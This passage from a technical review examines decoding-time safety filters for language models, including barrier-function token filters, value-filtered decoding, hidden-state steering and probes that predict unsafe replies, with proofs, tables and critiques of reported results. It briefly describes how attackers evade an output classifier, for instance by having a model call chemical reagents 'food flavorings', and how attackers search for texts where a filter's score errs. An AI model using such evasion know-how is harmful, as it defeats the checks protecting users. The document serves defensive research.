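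The results for RL-BRT-Align on all five models were as follows:

| Model | Average position of first flag | Otherwise unsafe replies made safe | Safe replies to all prompts, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | token 7.8 | 85% | 92.0%, 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | token 10.2 | 73% | 90.1%, 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | token 11.8 | 69% | 92.5%, 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | token 7.4 | 54% | 96.1%, 97.0% |
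| gpt-oss-20b | token 12.3 | 67% | 98.1%, 98.3% |

Karnik and Bansal write that the method anticipates harmful completions "7–10 tokens in advance", but they measured where the first flag occurs, not how far it precedes the harmful text. A flag at token 8 gives 22 tokens of warning if the insult comes at token 30, but none if it comes at token 7. They show individual replies where the flag came before the offensive words, but they do not report an average lead.

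BRT-Align steers the model by sampling changes to the hidden state whenever the estimated value falls to a threshold, then applying the change with the highest estimated value. On every model, this made more than half of the otherwise unsafe replies safe. Two earlier control-based methods, SaP and RE-Control, did so for between 12% and 48% of them. Most replies were already safe, so the gain over all prompts was between 0.2 and 5.8 percentage points.

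The two sets of figures are slightly inconsistent. If steering had made these shares of the unsafe replies safe and left every safe reply safe, the final safety rates would be one to two points higher than they are. Steering may have made some safe replies unsafe, but the measurements also used different random seeds.

Karnik and Bansal's results also warrant caution because the same classifier defined the training targets and graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that steering satisfies this classifier, but a human reader might disagree with its grades. They chose the steering settings on the BeaverTails test set, which was also part of the evaluation. They describe the changes to the hidden state as minimal, but on Qwen2-1.5B they allowed changes of length up to 100, when the longest hidden state had a length of 80. In one of their examples, steering replaced a disturbing reply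 with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but makes no sense.

### Whether probes predict or describe

An estimate of V from hidden states is useful only if those states contain information about what the model will write next. A probe might instead detect what the text already says or what the prompt is about. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning tested this and reached rather different conclusions.

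Kortukov and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the end of each sentence to predict the outcome probabilities they had estimated by repeated sampling. The behaviours included refusing harmful requests, following instructions hidden in other text, and flattering the user. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Their probability estimates were off by about 0.1 to 0.2 on average for free-form answers, and by 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions.

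The comparison most relevant to barriers used a second set of probes, trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred. These probes were significantly worse at predicting outcomes from the reasoning, though the gap shrank as the reasoning neared its end. A probe that detects bad text well may therefore not predict it well. Kortukov and colleagues also used the predictive probes to choose among ten candidate sentences at each step, which reduced the DeepSeek model's compliance with harmful requests from 70% to 29%.

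Fomin, David and LeVi report negative results in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B, after the opening of an unsafe reply, probes identified the subject area of the prompt with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

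In another test, a direction in the hidden states of a Qwen model perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. But the projection onto that direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply.

These findings are compatible, since Kortukov and colleagues tested on prompts from the same datasets they trained on, whereas Fomin and colleagues got their worst results when the subject or setting changed. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) also reports evidence that hidden states have some predictive value. A simple probe on hidden states during reasoning predicted the safety of the final response significantly better than human readers, language models or text classifiers did from the written reasoning.

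None of these tests measures how well a probe distinguishes between possible next tokens after the same partial text, which is the comparison a barrier filter makes. The prompt's subject is the same for every candidate token, so a probe that mainly detects the subject will give them nearly equal scores, leaving the filter little basis for choosing. A probe can have this problem even if its AUC across different prompts is high.

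### Errors in the score

Let ĥ be the estimated score and h the true one, and suppose they never differ by more than η on any text. If the filter keeps ĥ at or above a margin m that is larger than η, then

h ≥ ĥ − η ≥ m − η > 0.

With η = 0.05 and m = 0.08, the true score stays at 0.03 or higher. To enforce the margin, an engineer can apply the barrier condition to ĥ − m instead of ĥ. Singh and colleagues use this argument to justify replacing a toxicity classifier with a smoother approximation, which their method requires. Their "true" score is the original classifier's output, so the margin does not cover that classifier's mistakes.

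A blocklist's test can be wrong by up to η. The barrier condition also uses the current text's score, so its comparison of ĥ(x⊕t) with γĥ(x) can be wrong by up to (1 + γ)η, which is 1.8η at γ = 0.8.

Estimation errors also remove the guarantee that an allowed token exists. If V is exact, some token keeps the value at or above its current level. If the estimates can be off by up to η in either direction, that token may appear to lower the value by as much as 2η, and the filter may reject it.

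A bound η that holds for every text is hard to obtain. Tests measure average error, and the averages of 0.1 to 0.3 that Kortukov and colleagues found do not limit the worst case. A car sensor's error at 50 metres is a good guide to its error at 51 metres, but text has no such continuity, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Testing every case is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens.

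The true score is uncertain. Einbinder and colleagues used a language model to label responses as safe or unsafe, and they disagreed with its labels on 24 of 280 examples. If the true score is either 0 or 1, a confident mistake produces an error of nearly 1, which is larger than any usable margin.

The score's error rate can be much higher on text that has passed a filter than on ordinary text, because filtering selects for the score's errors. Suppose the score wrongly passes 1% of unsafe tokens. If no safe token is available and the filter keeps trying candidates until one passes, the token it accepts is certain to be one of those errors.

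Einbinder and colleagues do not need η because they calibrate their threshold on responses already known to be safe. The procedure limits the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs, and it works with any estimator, even a poor one. But the limit holds only on average, for new cases that resemble the calibration data, and it does not limit the number of unsafe responses that the filter misses.

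Attackers deliberately produce cases that do not resemble the calibration data. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who evaded a classifier that was given only the model's output by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Their replacement classifier was also given the user's prompt, and successful serious attacks fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. Roughly halving the rate is valuable in practice, but a uniform η is a much stronger requirement because a single text with a larger error violates it, and attackers search for such texts.

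## Removing tokens that break the condition

CBF-LLM, the filter that Miyaoka and Inoue proposed in August 2024, enforces the barrier condition by removing tokens. At each step, the language model computes its next-token distribution P. The filter sets the probability of every token that breaks the condition to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The program then draws the next token from this new distribution, Q. In November 2025, Miyaoka and Inoue submitted an extended version of the paper with a larger test and a variant that checks several tokens at a time.

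### How the filter picks a token

To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, CBF-LLM starts with the most probable tokens and stops early:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most probable token to the least probable.
2. Append the next token t on this list to the text x and compute h(x⊕t).
3. If h(x⊕t) ≥ γh(x), add t to the allowed set and keep its probability P[t]. Otherwise set its probability to zero.
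4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the allowed set holds K tokens, then set the probabilities of all remaining tokens to zero.
5. Divide each kept probability by the sum of the kept probabilities, and draw the next token.

In the earlier four-token example, with γ = 0.5 and K = 2, the filter first scores "fine" (probability 0.4), which passes, then "odd" (0.3), which fails, then "great" (0.2), which passes. It now has two passing tokens, so it stops without scoring "awful". Dividing 0.4 and 0.2 by their sum, 0.6, gives "fine" a probability of 67% and "great" 33%.

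Ordinary top-k sampling with k = 2 would have kept "fine" and "odd", and a filter that tested only those two would have left only "fine". CBF-LLM keeps testing tokens until K have passed, so it always has the same number of options, but some may come from far down the list. The loop has no other exit, so it can run indefinitely when too few tokens pass.

### The smallest change to the model's probabilities

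A safety filter for a car applies the permitted input closest to the driver's. To do the same for a probability distribution, Miyaoka and Inoue measure closeness by KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over t of Q[t] × ln(Q[t] / P[t]).

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that removing the disallowed tokens from P and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives the distribution with the least KL divergence from P among all distributions over the allowed tokens.

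The proof is short. Let Z be the total probability that P gives to the allowed set, and let R be the rescaled distribution, with R[t] = P[t]/Z for allowed tokens and zero for all others. For an allowed token, P[t] = Z × R[t]. Any Q that draws only allowed tokens therefore satisfies

KL(Q‖P) = sum over t of Q[t] × ln(Q[t] / (Z × R[t])) = KL(Q‖R) − ln Z,

where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities Q[t] add up to one. Z doesn't depend on Q, so only KL(Q‖R) can be made smaller. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore Q = R, and the divergence that remains is −ln Z.

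The divergence caused by filtering thus depends only on the total probability the model gives the allowed tokens. In the four-token example, this total is 90% at γ = 0, 60% at γ = 0.5 and 20% at γ = 1, so the divergences are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.609. Any other split among the allowed tokens gives a larger divergence. At γ = 0.5, for instance, drawing "great" and "fine" equally often gives about 0.570.

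When K cuts the search short, Z is the total probability of the K collected tokens, so the resulting distribution is somewhat further from P than it would be with the full allowed set. The program can avoid this by drawing a token from P, testing it, and drawing again whenever the token fails. The accepted token then follows the distribution R exactly. On average this takes 1/Z draws, which is 1.1 at γ = 0 in the example and 5 at γ = 1. By comparison, CBF-LLM with K = 30 scores at least 30 candidates for every token it writes.

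Removing tokens leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining ones unchanged. "Fine" was twice as likely as "great" before filtering and still is afterwards. In a Japanese conference paper from March 2025, *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* ("Add-on LLM alignment"), Miyaoka and Inoue contrast this with the usual mathematics of training from feedback. There the ideal solution multiplies each probability by an exponential function of a reward, rather than by 0 or 1 as CBF-LLM does, so it also shifts the balance among acceptable outputs.

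The theorem applies to one token at a time, and making the smallest change at each step does not necessarily make the smallest change to the whole text. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50% and both pass. After the first, 90% of the model's next choices would pass, and after the second only 10%. The filter still draws the two tokens equally often, and the resulting distribution over two-token texts has a KL divergence of about 1.20 nats from the model's. The closest allowed distribution would choose the first token 90% of the time, with a divergence of 0.69 nats. Finding it requires knowing how likely each continuation is to stay allowed, which a classifier that scores only the text so far does not estimate.

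### One prompt, one hundred samples

For the first experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue used Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and the sentiment barrier described earlier, which is positive only when "positive" is the classifier's most probable label. Every text began "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", which invites a discouraging continuation. They generated 100 samples of up to 30 new tokens, with K = 30 and temperature 1, and counted how many candidates each filter rejected on average:

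| Filter | γ | Rejected tokens per text |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist (α = 1) | 0 | 209.79 |
| Barrier, α = 0.8 | 0.2 | 137.90 |
| Barrier, α = 0.3 | 0.7 | 161.59 |

The barrier filters must have rejected fewer tokens overall than the blocklist because they led the model to write different texts. For any given text with a positive score, a barrier filter rejects every token that the blocklist rejects, and possibly more.

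A filter that keeps the text well inside the safe set may have less to reject later. In the paper's plots, the scores tended to gather around two values without a filter and under the blocklist. At α = 0.8 one cluster was faint, and at α = 0.3 only one cluster remained. The blocklist also tends to leave the score near zero. A token that lowers the score by 0.1 fails the blocklist's test at a score of 0.05, but at 0.8 it passes even with α = 0.3, which allows the score to fall to 0.56.

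This is the best experimental argument for using a barrier condition on text instead of a blocklist, but it comes from one prompt, and the averages have no error bars. The number of rejected tokens is also a poor measure of how much a filter interferes. Rejecting 200 tokens with a combined probability of 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the original distribution, while rejecting a single token with a probability of 60% gives 0.92. Miyaoka and Inoue proved that their filter minimises the KL divergence at each step, but they did not measure it in the experiments.

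They also write that all texts were positive under the blocklist and both barrier filters. The classifier was almost certain to rate them positive, since the program can only draw tokens that have already passed the classifier's test. The printed samples are less convincing. One blocklist text, addressed to the aspiring researcher, includes the line "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." A text written at α = 0.8 includes the words "you cannot be happy when you are busy working all day". Most readers would call the first discouraging, yet its score was positive after every token.

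### One hundred random openings

The March 2025 experiment used more varied prompts. Miyaoka and Inoue took the first five tokens of 100 random Reddit posts and had Llama 3 8B continue each one with and without a filter at α = 0.6 (γ = 0.4). They then asked GPT-4 to rate how natural each text sounded.

| Measure | Without filter | With filter (γ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts with h below zero at the end | 0.65 | 0.00 |
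| Naturalness, average and standard deviation | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.59 ± 0.21 |
| Seconds per token | 0.113 ± 0.005 | 0.137 ± 0.041 |

The first row again uses the filter's own classifier. Some of the random openings may have had negative scores. But at γ = 0.4, the barrier condition requires the score of such a text to be no more than about 0.0001 below zero after ten tokens, so a final share of 0.00 is expected.

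The 65% for unfiltered text partly reflects the choice of barrier, which counts neutral text as unsafe. Much of what people write on Reddit is neutral. Without the filter, the model continued "I got excited hoping to" with a complaint about a disappointing video game, which is negative but harmless. In another case, the filter prevented an insult. Without it, the model completed "So, you're pretty" with "much a complete and total failure" and went on to call the reader an idiot. With the filter, it praised the reader's skill with software.

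Naturalness fell by 0.03. With 100 texts on each side and the standard deviations in the table, this difference has a standard error of about 0.027, so the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of about 0.08. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that the filter caused no large deterioration, which is a fair reading. The judge, GPT-4, is at least separate from the classifier. One filtered sample does contain obvious nonsense, referring to "people in their 2,0,0,0s", at a setting far from the strictest.

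### Seven settings compared

Only the November 2025 paper tests the retention factor across its full range. Miyaoka and Inoue again used Llama 3 8B, five-token Reddit openings, K = 30 and up to 30 new tokens. They selected 50 openings that scored positive but whose unfiltered continuations scored negative. They rated naturalness and positiveness with G-Eval, which involves giving another language model a list of evaluation steps and prompting it for a score.

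| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Candidates scored per new token | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | none | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 42 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 40 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 46 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 41 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 49 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
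| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 380 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The third column is calculated from the second, given that the filter accepts 30 candidates at each step and the rejected ones are spread over about 30 steps.

Here positiveness scores from a judge other than the filter's classifier also rose, from 0.242 without a filter to between 0.350 and 0.385 at every setting below γ = 1. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because Miyaoka and Inoue chose openings on which the unfiltered model had already failed. If they rated those same failed continuations, the unfiltered score is lower than it would be for fresh ones. The filtered averages are also modest for texts that the classifier labels positive at every token.

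The retention factor made little visible difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.8. The blocklist scored higher than γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 on both naturalness and positiveness. Compared with γ = 0.4, it scored 0.006 lower on naturalness and 0.005 higher on positiveness. Texts at γ = 0.8 were slightly more positive and slightly less natural than those under the blocklist. The table has no error bars, but if naturalness varied from text to text by about 0.2, as it did in March, an average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. The naturalness averages from γ = 0 to γ = 0.8 all lie within 0.037 of each other. Using the same openings in every row may make the comparisons somewhat more precise, but hardly enough to rank the settings.

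The rejection counts also do not clearly repeat the 2024 result. The lowest count is again at γ = 0.2, but it is 19% below the blocklist's, compared with 34% in 2024. At γ = 0.7, the 2024 filter rejected 23% fewer tokens than the blocklist. At the neighbouring settings in 2025, the filter rejected 9% fewer (γ = 0.6) and 56% more (γ = 0.8), and at γ = 0.4 it rejected 27% more. A real effect of staying away from the edge would probably make the counts change more smoothly with γ.

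Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that γ adjusts a trade-off between positiveness and gentle intervention, and they recommend a value strictly between 0 and 1. But they mislabel γ = 1 as the blocklist, which is γ = 0 by their own definition, so the poor results at γ = 1 wrongly count against the blocklist. This undermines their recommendation, because no intermediate setting clearly beats γ = 0.

In these results, nearly all of the change occurs between γ = 0.8 and γ = 1. This is probably because the score can drift down slowly. After 30 tokens, the condition guarantees only about 0.1% of the starting score at γ = 0.8, compared with about 21% at γ = 0.95 and 74% at γ = 0.99. If any settings produce noticeably more positive text without the damage seen at γ = 1, they are probably in this range, but Miyaoka and Inoue tested none of them.

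### How the strictest setting produces "#eaa."

At γ = 1, no token may lower the score. The sentiment score cannot exceed 1, so each gain leaves less room for the next and makes more tokens fail. In the 2025 test, the filter rejected about 350 candidates for each token generated, or 92% of those it scored. One text began "I agree with you on", continued sensibly for a few words, and ended "#fantastic story. #lovely #fun #easter #eaa."

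Both the failing tokens and the search for 30 replacements contribute to this. Suppose two of the passing tokens have probabilities of 0.004 and 0.002, and the other 28 have 0.0002 each. The model would almost never write any of those 28 on its own, since their combined probability is 0.0056. But the kept tokens total only 0.0116, so after rescaling, the program draws one of them 48% of the time. With K = 2, it would never draw any of the 28. The model then continues from that odd token, which makes another odd token more likely.

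A large K does no such harm when the probable tokens pass. If the most probable token has a probability of 90% and passes, it keeps at least 90% after rescaling, however many rare tokens also pass. The harm can occur when the kept total Z is small, which is exactly when the KL divergence is high. At Z = 0.0116, the divergence is about 4.5, compared with 1.6 at the strictest setting in the four-token example. The theorem still holds when the output is nonsense, because Q is the closest distribution to P that the allowed tokens permit, but it can still be far from P.

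The classifier may also be a source of the hashtags. It belongs to a family of models trained on Twitter posts, so it plausibly scores a string of cheerful hashtags as very positive. Under γ = 1 the filter searches for whatever raises the score, and a quirk of the classifier can raise it as well as real enthusiasm can.

Oddly, the naturalness ratings hardly reflect this, averaging 0.324 at γ = 1 and 0.327 at γ = 0.8. Either the hashtag text was unusually bad for its setting, or the judging model does not penalize hashtags much. Miyaoka and Inoue name more objective evaluation as a priority for future work.

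### Checking three tokens at a time

The November 2025 paper's multi-step version allows sentences that start badly and end well. It generates blocks of H tokens with the unmodified model and tests the text only at the end of each block. It keeps a block y if h(x⊕y) ≥ γh(x), continues until it has K such blocks, and then chooses one of them. The score may fall below zero inside a block, so with H = 3 the guarantee covers only every third token. A chatbot that normally displays each token as soon as it is chosen would have to hold back the text until the block is complete.

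Miyaoka and Inoue compared this method with blockwise best-of-K, from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which draws exactly K blocks and keeps the one with the highest score, even if it isn't good enough. Both methods used three-token blocks and the same 50 openings. Miyaoka and Inoue's notation is inconsistent, so the retention factor could have been either 0.2 or 0.8.

| K | Non-positive texts, filter | Non-positive texts, best-of-K | Naturalness, filter | Naturalness, best-of-K |
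|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 0.722 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 0.718 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.727 | 0.701 |

If the sentiment classifier decided which texts were non-positive, the filter's construction again guarantees its 0% rates. The comparison at K = 2 is also uneven, because best-of-K must choose between two blocks even if both are bad, while the filter can discard any number of blocks before it finds two that pass. If best-of-K could draw again whenever its best block scored below zero, it would also reach 0%. The result therefore supports testing a block before accepting it, which a blocklist also does, but it is not evidence for the retention factor.

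The naturalness ratings are harder to explain. Choosing between two blocks changes the model's output less than choosing among five, yet best-of-K received its lowest rating at K = 2. Ratings in this test were also about twice as high as those in the comparison of seven settings, where unfiltered text scored 0.375. In March, unfiltered continuations of random openings scored 0.62. The same model generated all of these texts, so the naturalness scale seems to have shifted between experiments, and only ratings within the same table can be compared.

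The filter's advantage in naturalness may come partly from the algorithm counting the model's probabilities twice. Suppose the model writes block A twice as often as block B, and both pass. A then appears about twice as often as B among the collected candidates. The last step chooses among the candidates in proportion to the model's probabilities, so each copy of A has twice the weight of each copy of B. With many candidates, the program selects A about four times as often as B. This favours conventional text, much as a lower temperature does, and conventional text probably sounds more natural.

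It also means that the minimum-KL theorem doesn't hold for blocks. The theorem would hold if the method accepted the first block that passes, because that block follows the model's own distribution restricted to allowed blocks. This is the same as setting K = 1, and it needs fewer draws than any tested setting.

The filter's reported time is also lower, at 0.157 seconds per token against 0.309 for best-of-K with K = 2. But the filter must draw at least as many blocks as best-of-K, so the difference has to come from how the two programs were written.

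### Other goals and several filters

In principle, the same procedure works for any goal that has a classifier. Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka used it to keep Llama 3 8B on a given subject in their 2026 conference paper, *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*. They report that it was effective with both neutral prompts and prompts meant to draw the model off topic. Specialised advice services and educational chatbots need to stay on topic, so a topic score may be more useful for them than a cheerfulness score.

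Miyaoka and Inoue also suggest connecting several filters in series, for example one for positive text and another for text that children can understand. The combined allowed set contains the tokens that pass both tests, and the KL divergence is −ln of their total probability. If each filter keeps 60% of the probability, the pair may keep between 20% and 60%, which gives a KL divergence between 0.51 and 1.61. The early stopping rule needs to change for filters in series, because if the first filter passes on only its 30 collected tokens, the second can choose only from those, even when better candidates that pass both tests come later on the list. Testing each candidate against both conditions before counting it towards K avoids this problem.

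*IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology* published the extended paper online in March 2026. Keio University's announcement, *AI の失言を避けよ！* (2026), roughly "Keep AI from misspeaking!", presents the method as a core technology for AI safety that will also help make systems robust against malicious input. It cites the demonstration on positive text. None of the three tests, one in 2024 and two in 2025, included a user trying to defeat the filter, and all three used a base model that had not been trained to act as a chatbot.

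## Reweighting tokens instead of removing them

CBF-LLM gives every failing token a probability of zero, however narrowly it fails. A softer rule requires only that the next score be high enough on average, weighted by the new probabilities Q:

sum over t of Q[t] × h(x⊕t) ≥ γh(x).

A token that fails on its own can then remain available, as long as better tokens make up for it.

### The closest distribution that meets the condition on average

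As before, the filter should choose the Q with the smallest KL divergence from the model's distribution P. Take any number λ ≥ 0 and define

R[t] = P[t] × exp(λh(x⊕t)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For each token, ln(Q[t]/P[t]) equals ln(Q[t]/R[t]) + λh(x⊕t) − ln Z. Averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖R) + λ × (average of h under Q) − ln Z.

If Q meets the condition, the average of h under Q is at least γh(x). KL(Q‖R) is never negative, so KL(Q‖P) is at least λγh(x) − ln Z. R reaches this bound if λ makes R's average exactly γh(x), so the best choice is Q = R. Raising λ moves R's average towards the highest score of any token, so a suitable λ exists whenever some token scores above γh(x). If P already meets the condition, λ is zero and the filter leaves P unchanged.

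At temperature 1, multiplying a token's probability by exp(λh) is the same as adding λh to its logit. The control input therefore makes a small change to every logit, raising it for tokens with positive scores and lowering it for tokens with negative ones.

In the earlier four-token example the current score is 0.6, and the two rules give these probabilities:

| Token | h(x⊕t) | Model | Average rule, γ = 0.5 | Removal, γ = 0.5 | Average rule, γ = 1 | Removal, γ = 1 |
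|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.7 | 20% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 74.6% | 100% |
| fine | 0.35 | 40% | 40.3% | 66.7% | 21.2% | 0% |
| odd | 0.1 | 30% | 29.2% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| awful | −0.2 | 10% | 9.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

At γ = 0.5, the average only has to rise from 0.29 to 0.30. A λ of about 0.14 achieves this with a KL divergence of 0.0007, compared with 0.511 for removal. But "awful" still has a probability of about 9%, so roughly one draw in eleven takes the text out of the safe set. If the rule holds at every step, the average score over all possible texts is at least γᵏh(x₀) after k tokens, but an individual text can score lower than that.

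### Why the average rule does nothing in safe states

Some choices of score can make this rule even weaker. Let V(x) be the probability that the unmodified model finishes the text safely. V(x) equals the average of V over the model's next tokens, so with the barrier h = V − c, the average next score under P is h(x). Whenever h(x) ≥ 0, this average is at least γh(x) for every γ from 0 to 1, so λ is zero and the model continues unmodified.

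Suppose again that "great", "fine", "odd" and "awful" lead to values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the current value is 0.80. With c = 0.5, the average rule leaves the 10% chance of "awful" unchanged and intervenes only after V has dropped to 0.1. At γ = 0, it must then bring the average value of the next text up to 0.5. If tokens that would restore V to 0.9 have a total probability of 5%, and the others would leave V near 0.06, the rule has to raise that total to about 52%.

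Einbinder and colleagues derive this version of the rule and prove that a text generated entirely under it ends safely with probability at least c. At c = 0.5 this guarantee is weak, whereas removing every token with V below 0.5 would make every complete text safe if V were exact.

Most practical reweighting methods use P × exp(λV) with one fixed λ everywhere, rather than solving for λ at each step. This maximises the average of V minus 1/λ times the KL divergence. A fixed λ also changes the probabilities in safe states. In the example, λ = 2 cuts "awful" from 10% to 2.3%. λ = 10 almost eliminates it, but also cuts "odd" from 30% to 13%, although the model would finish safely 80% of the time after "odd". Removal at c = 0.5 would raise "odd" to 33%.

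### A small chance of failure at each token

Miyaoka and Inoue mention a relaxation, between the average rule and full removal, that lets the sampled token fail the barrier condition with some small probability ε. If the model's own chance of a failing token is larger than ε, the closest Q scales the failing tokens down by the same factor until they total ε, and scales the passing ones up to fill the rest. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 1% in the example, "great" gets 33%, "fine" 66%, "odd" 0.75% and "awful" 0.25%. The KL divergence falls modestly, from 0.511 to 0.459.

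The permitted chances accumulate over a reply. With an independent 1% chance at each of 200 tokens, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Keeping the total at 1% would limit each token's chance to about 0.005%. The KL divergence in the example would then be 0.510, practically the same as for full removal.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) does similar accounting for KL divergence. It uses this measure to keep a model's output close to that of a second model with a low risk of reproducing copyrighted text. A budget for the whole text is hard to enforce directly, so the method gives every token the same small budget. The whole-text budget holds if the per-token budget times the maximum number of tokens does not exceed it.

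The 87% figure assumes that every token carries an equal and independent risk. A well-known argument about accuracy makes the same assumption when it concludes that a 1% error rate per token leaves only 37% of 100-token outputs correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this assumption, proposing that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the others. If only 10 of the 200 tokens carried a 1% risk and the others carried none, the chance of a failure would be under 10%. The risk is also lower than the filter allows wherever the model gives failing tokens a probability below ε. An engineer can't rely on either effect in advance, but limiting the total risk across tokens doesn't require independence, because the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the chances per token.

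A text can fail in this sense and still be safe. For example, "odd" breaks the condition at γ = 0.5, but the text still scores 0.1. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which an output fails only when its accumulated error exceeds a budget. The closest equivalent for safety is the probability that h falls below zero at any point in the text.

### Bounds for stochastic barrier functions

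Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, answer this question for robots subject to random disturbances. They start from the average condition and compare two upper bounds on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps.

The older limit comes from Ville's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and its average never rises, its chance of ever exceeding L times its starting value is at most 1/L. Suppose h never exceeds B, and γ = 1, so the average of h never falls. Then B − h is never negative and its average never rises. It starts at B − h(x₀), and the text leaves the safe set when it exceeds B. The chance of this is at most (B − h(x₀))/B, or 1 − h(x₀)/B. For smaller γ, the limit after k steps is

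1 − γᵏh(x₀)/B.

The second limit, which Cosner and colleagues derive from Freedman's inequality, does not need an upper bound on h. It needs a number d such that h never lands more than d below its predicted average in one step, and a limit σ² on the variance of each step. With a = γᵏh(x₀)/d and b = kσ²/d², the probability of leaving the safe set within k steps is at most

(b / (a + b))^(a + b) × eᵃ.

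The table shows both limits for a text that starts at 0.6, with γ = 0.99 and B = 1. For Freedman's limit, suppose d = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, which would mean that most tokens barely change the score.

| Tokens | Ville's limit | Freedman's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 16% |
| 30 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |
| 200 | 92% | 99% |

Freedman's limit is useful for a phrase but nearly useless for a few paragraphs. Cosner and colleagues mention a tighter version for γ below 1, but it only lowers the 200-token figure to about 98%. At γ = 0.8, Ville's limit already exceeds 99.9% after 30 tokens. By then the lower bound on the average score is close to zero, so it provides almost no evidence that the text is still safe.

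The assumptions are also harder to meet for text. A robot's designers can often bound a disturbance, but one word can drop a classifier's score from near its maximum to below zero. Cosner and colleagues give conditions under which Freedman's limit is guaranteed to be tighter, and for a score capped at 1 these require d to be below 0.39. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the first two rows of the table show.

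A value function avoids the decay with length. Under the unmodified model, the expected next value of V equals its current value, so γ = 1 applies without any intervention. With h = V − c and B = 1 − c, Ville's limit becomes (1 − V(x₀))/(1 − c). For a prompt with V = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the chance that V ever falls below the threshold is at most 10%, whether the reply has 20 tokens or 2,000. This adds little about safety, since V = 0.95 already means that 5% of replies end badly, but it does limit how often a filter with that threshold would have to intervene. Einbinder and colleagues build on a similar argument.

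### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues published a method in May 2026 that keeps only tokens with V(x⊕t) ≥ c and rescales their probabilities. They do not use the term "barrier function", but their rule is the barrier condition at γ = 0 with h = V − c. Their proof that rescaling gives the smallest KL divergence matches the one for CBF-LLM. The method differs from a blocklist on sentiment or toxicity because its score, V, estimates how the text will end.

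To choose a token, the program draws one candidate from the model and accepts it if its estimated value is at least c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none does, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filter never lowers the probability of a safe ending if V is exact, and that this probability stays at or above c throughout. With an exact V, the filter would do better than the second result guarantees, because it would accept a complete text only if that text is safe. Any unsafe replies in the experiments must therefore come from errors in the estimate of V or from steps where no candidate passed.

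### How often the filter disturbs a safe reply

The paper mainly addresses unnecessary intervention. If the unmodified model would have written a safe reply but V dips below c partway through, the filter rejects the token at that point and changes the reply for no benefit.

Let p be the model's probability of answering a given prompt safely. For each partial text x, Einbinder and colleagues define

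S(x) = (1 − V(x))/V(x) × p/(1 − p).

By Bayes' rule, S compares how likely the text so far is among unsafe replies with how likely it is among safe ones. It starts at 1, and its average over safe replies stays at 1. V falls below c exactly when S exceeds (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so Ville's inequality limits the chance of this in a safe reply to

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

The average of (1 − p)/p over the prompts behind safe replies is (1 − s)/s, where s is the overall share of safe replies. Prompts with a high p count for more in this average because they contribute more of the safe replies. If 86% of replies are safe, the filter disturbs at most 5% of the safe ones at c = 0.25, 16% at c = 0.5 and 49% at c = 0.75. This limit does not depend on the reply's length.

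V stays the same on average from one token to the next, but an estimate of V may not, so the theorem does not cover the filter in practice. The probes were also poorly calibrated, with predicted probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by 0.13 to 0.20 on average. They still ranked safe replies above unsafe ones well, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 in every quarter of the reply.

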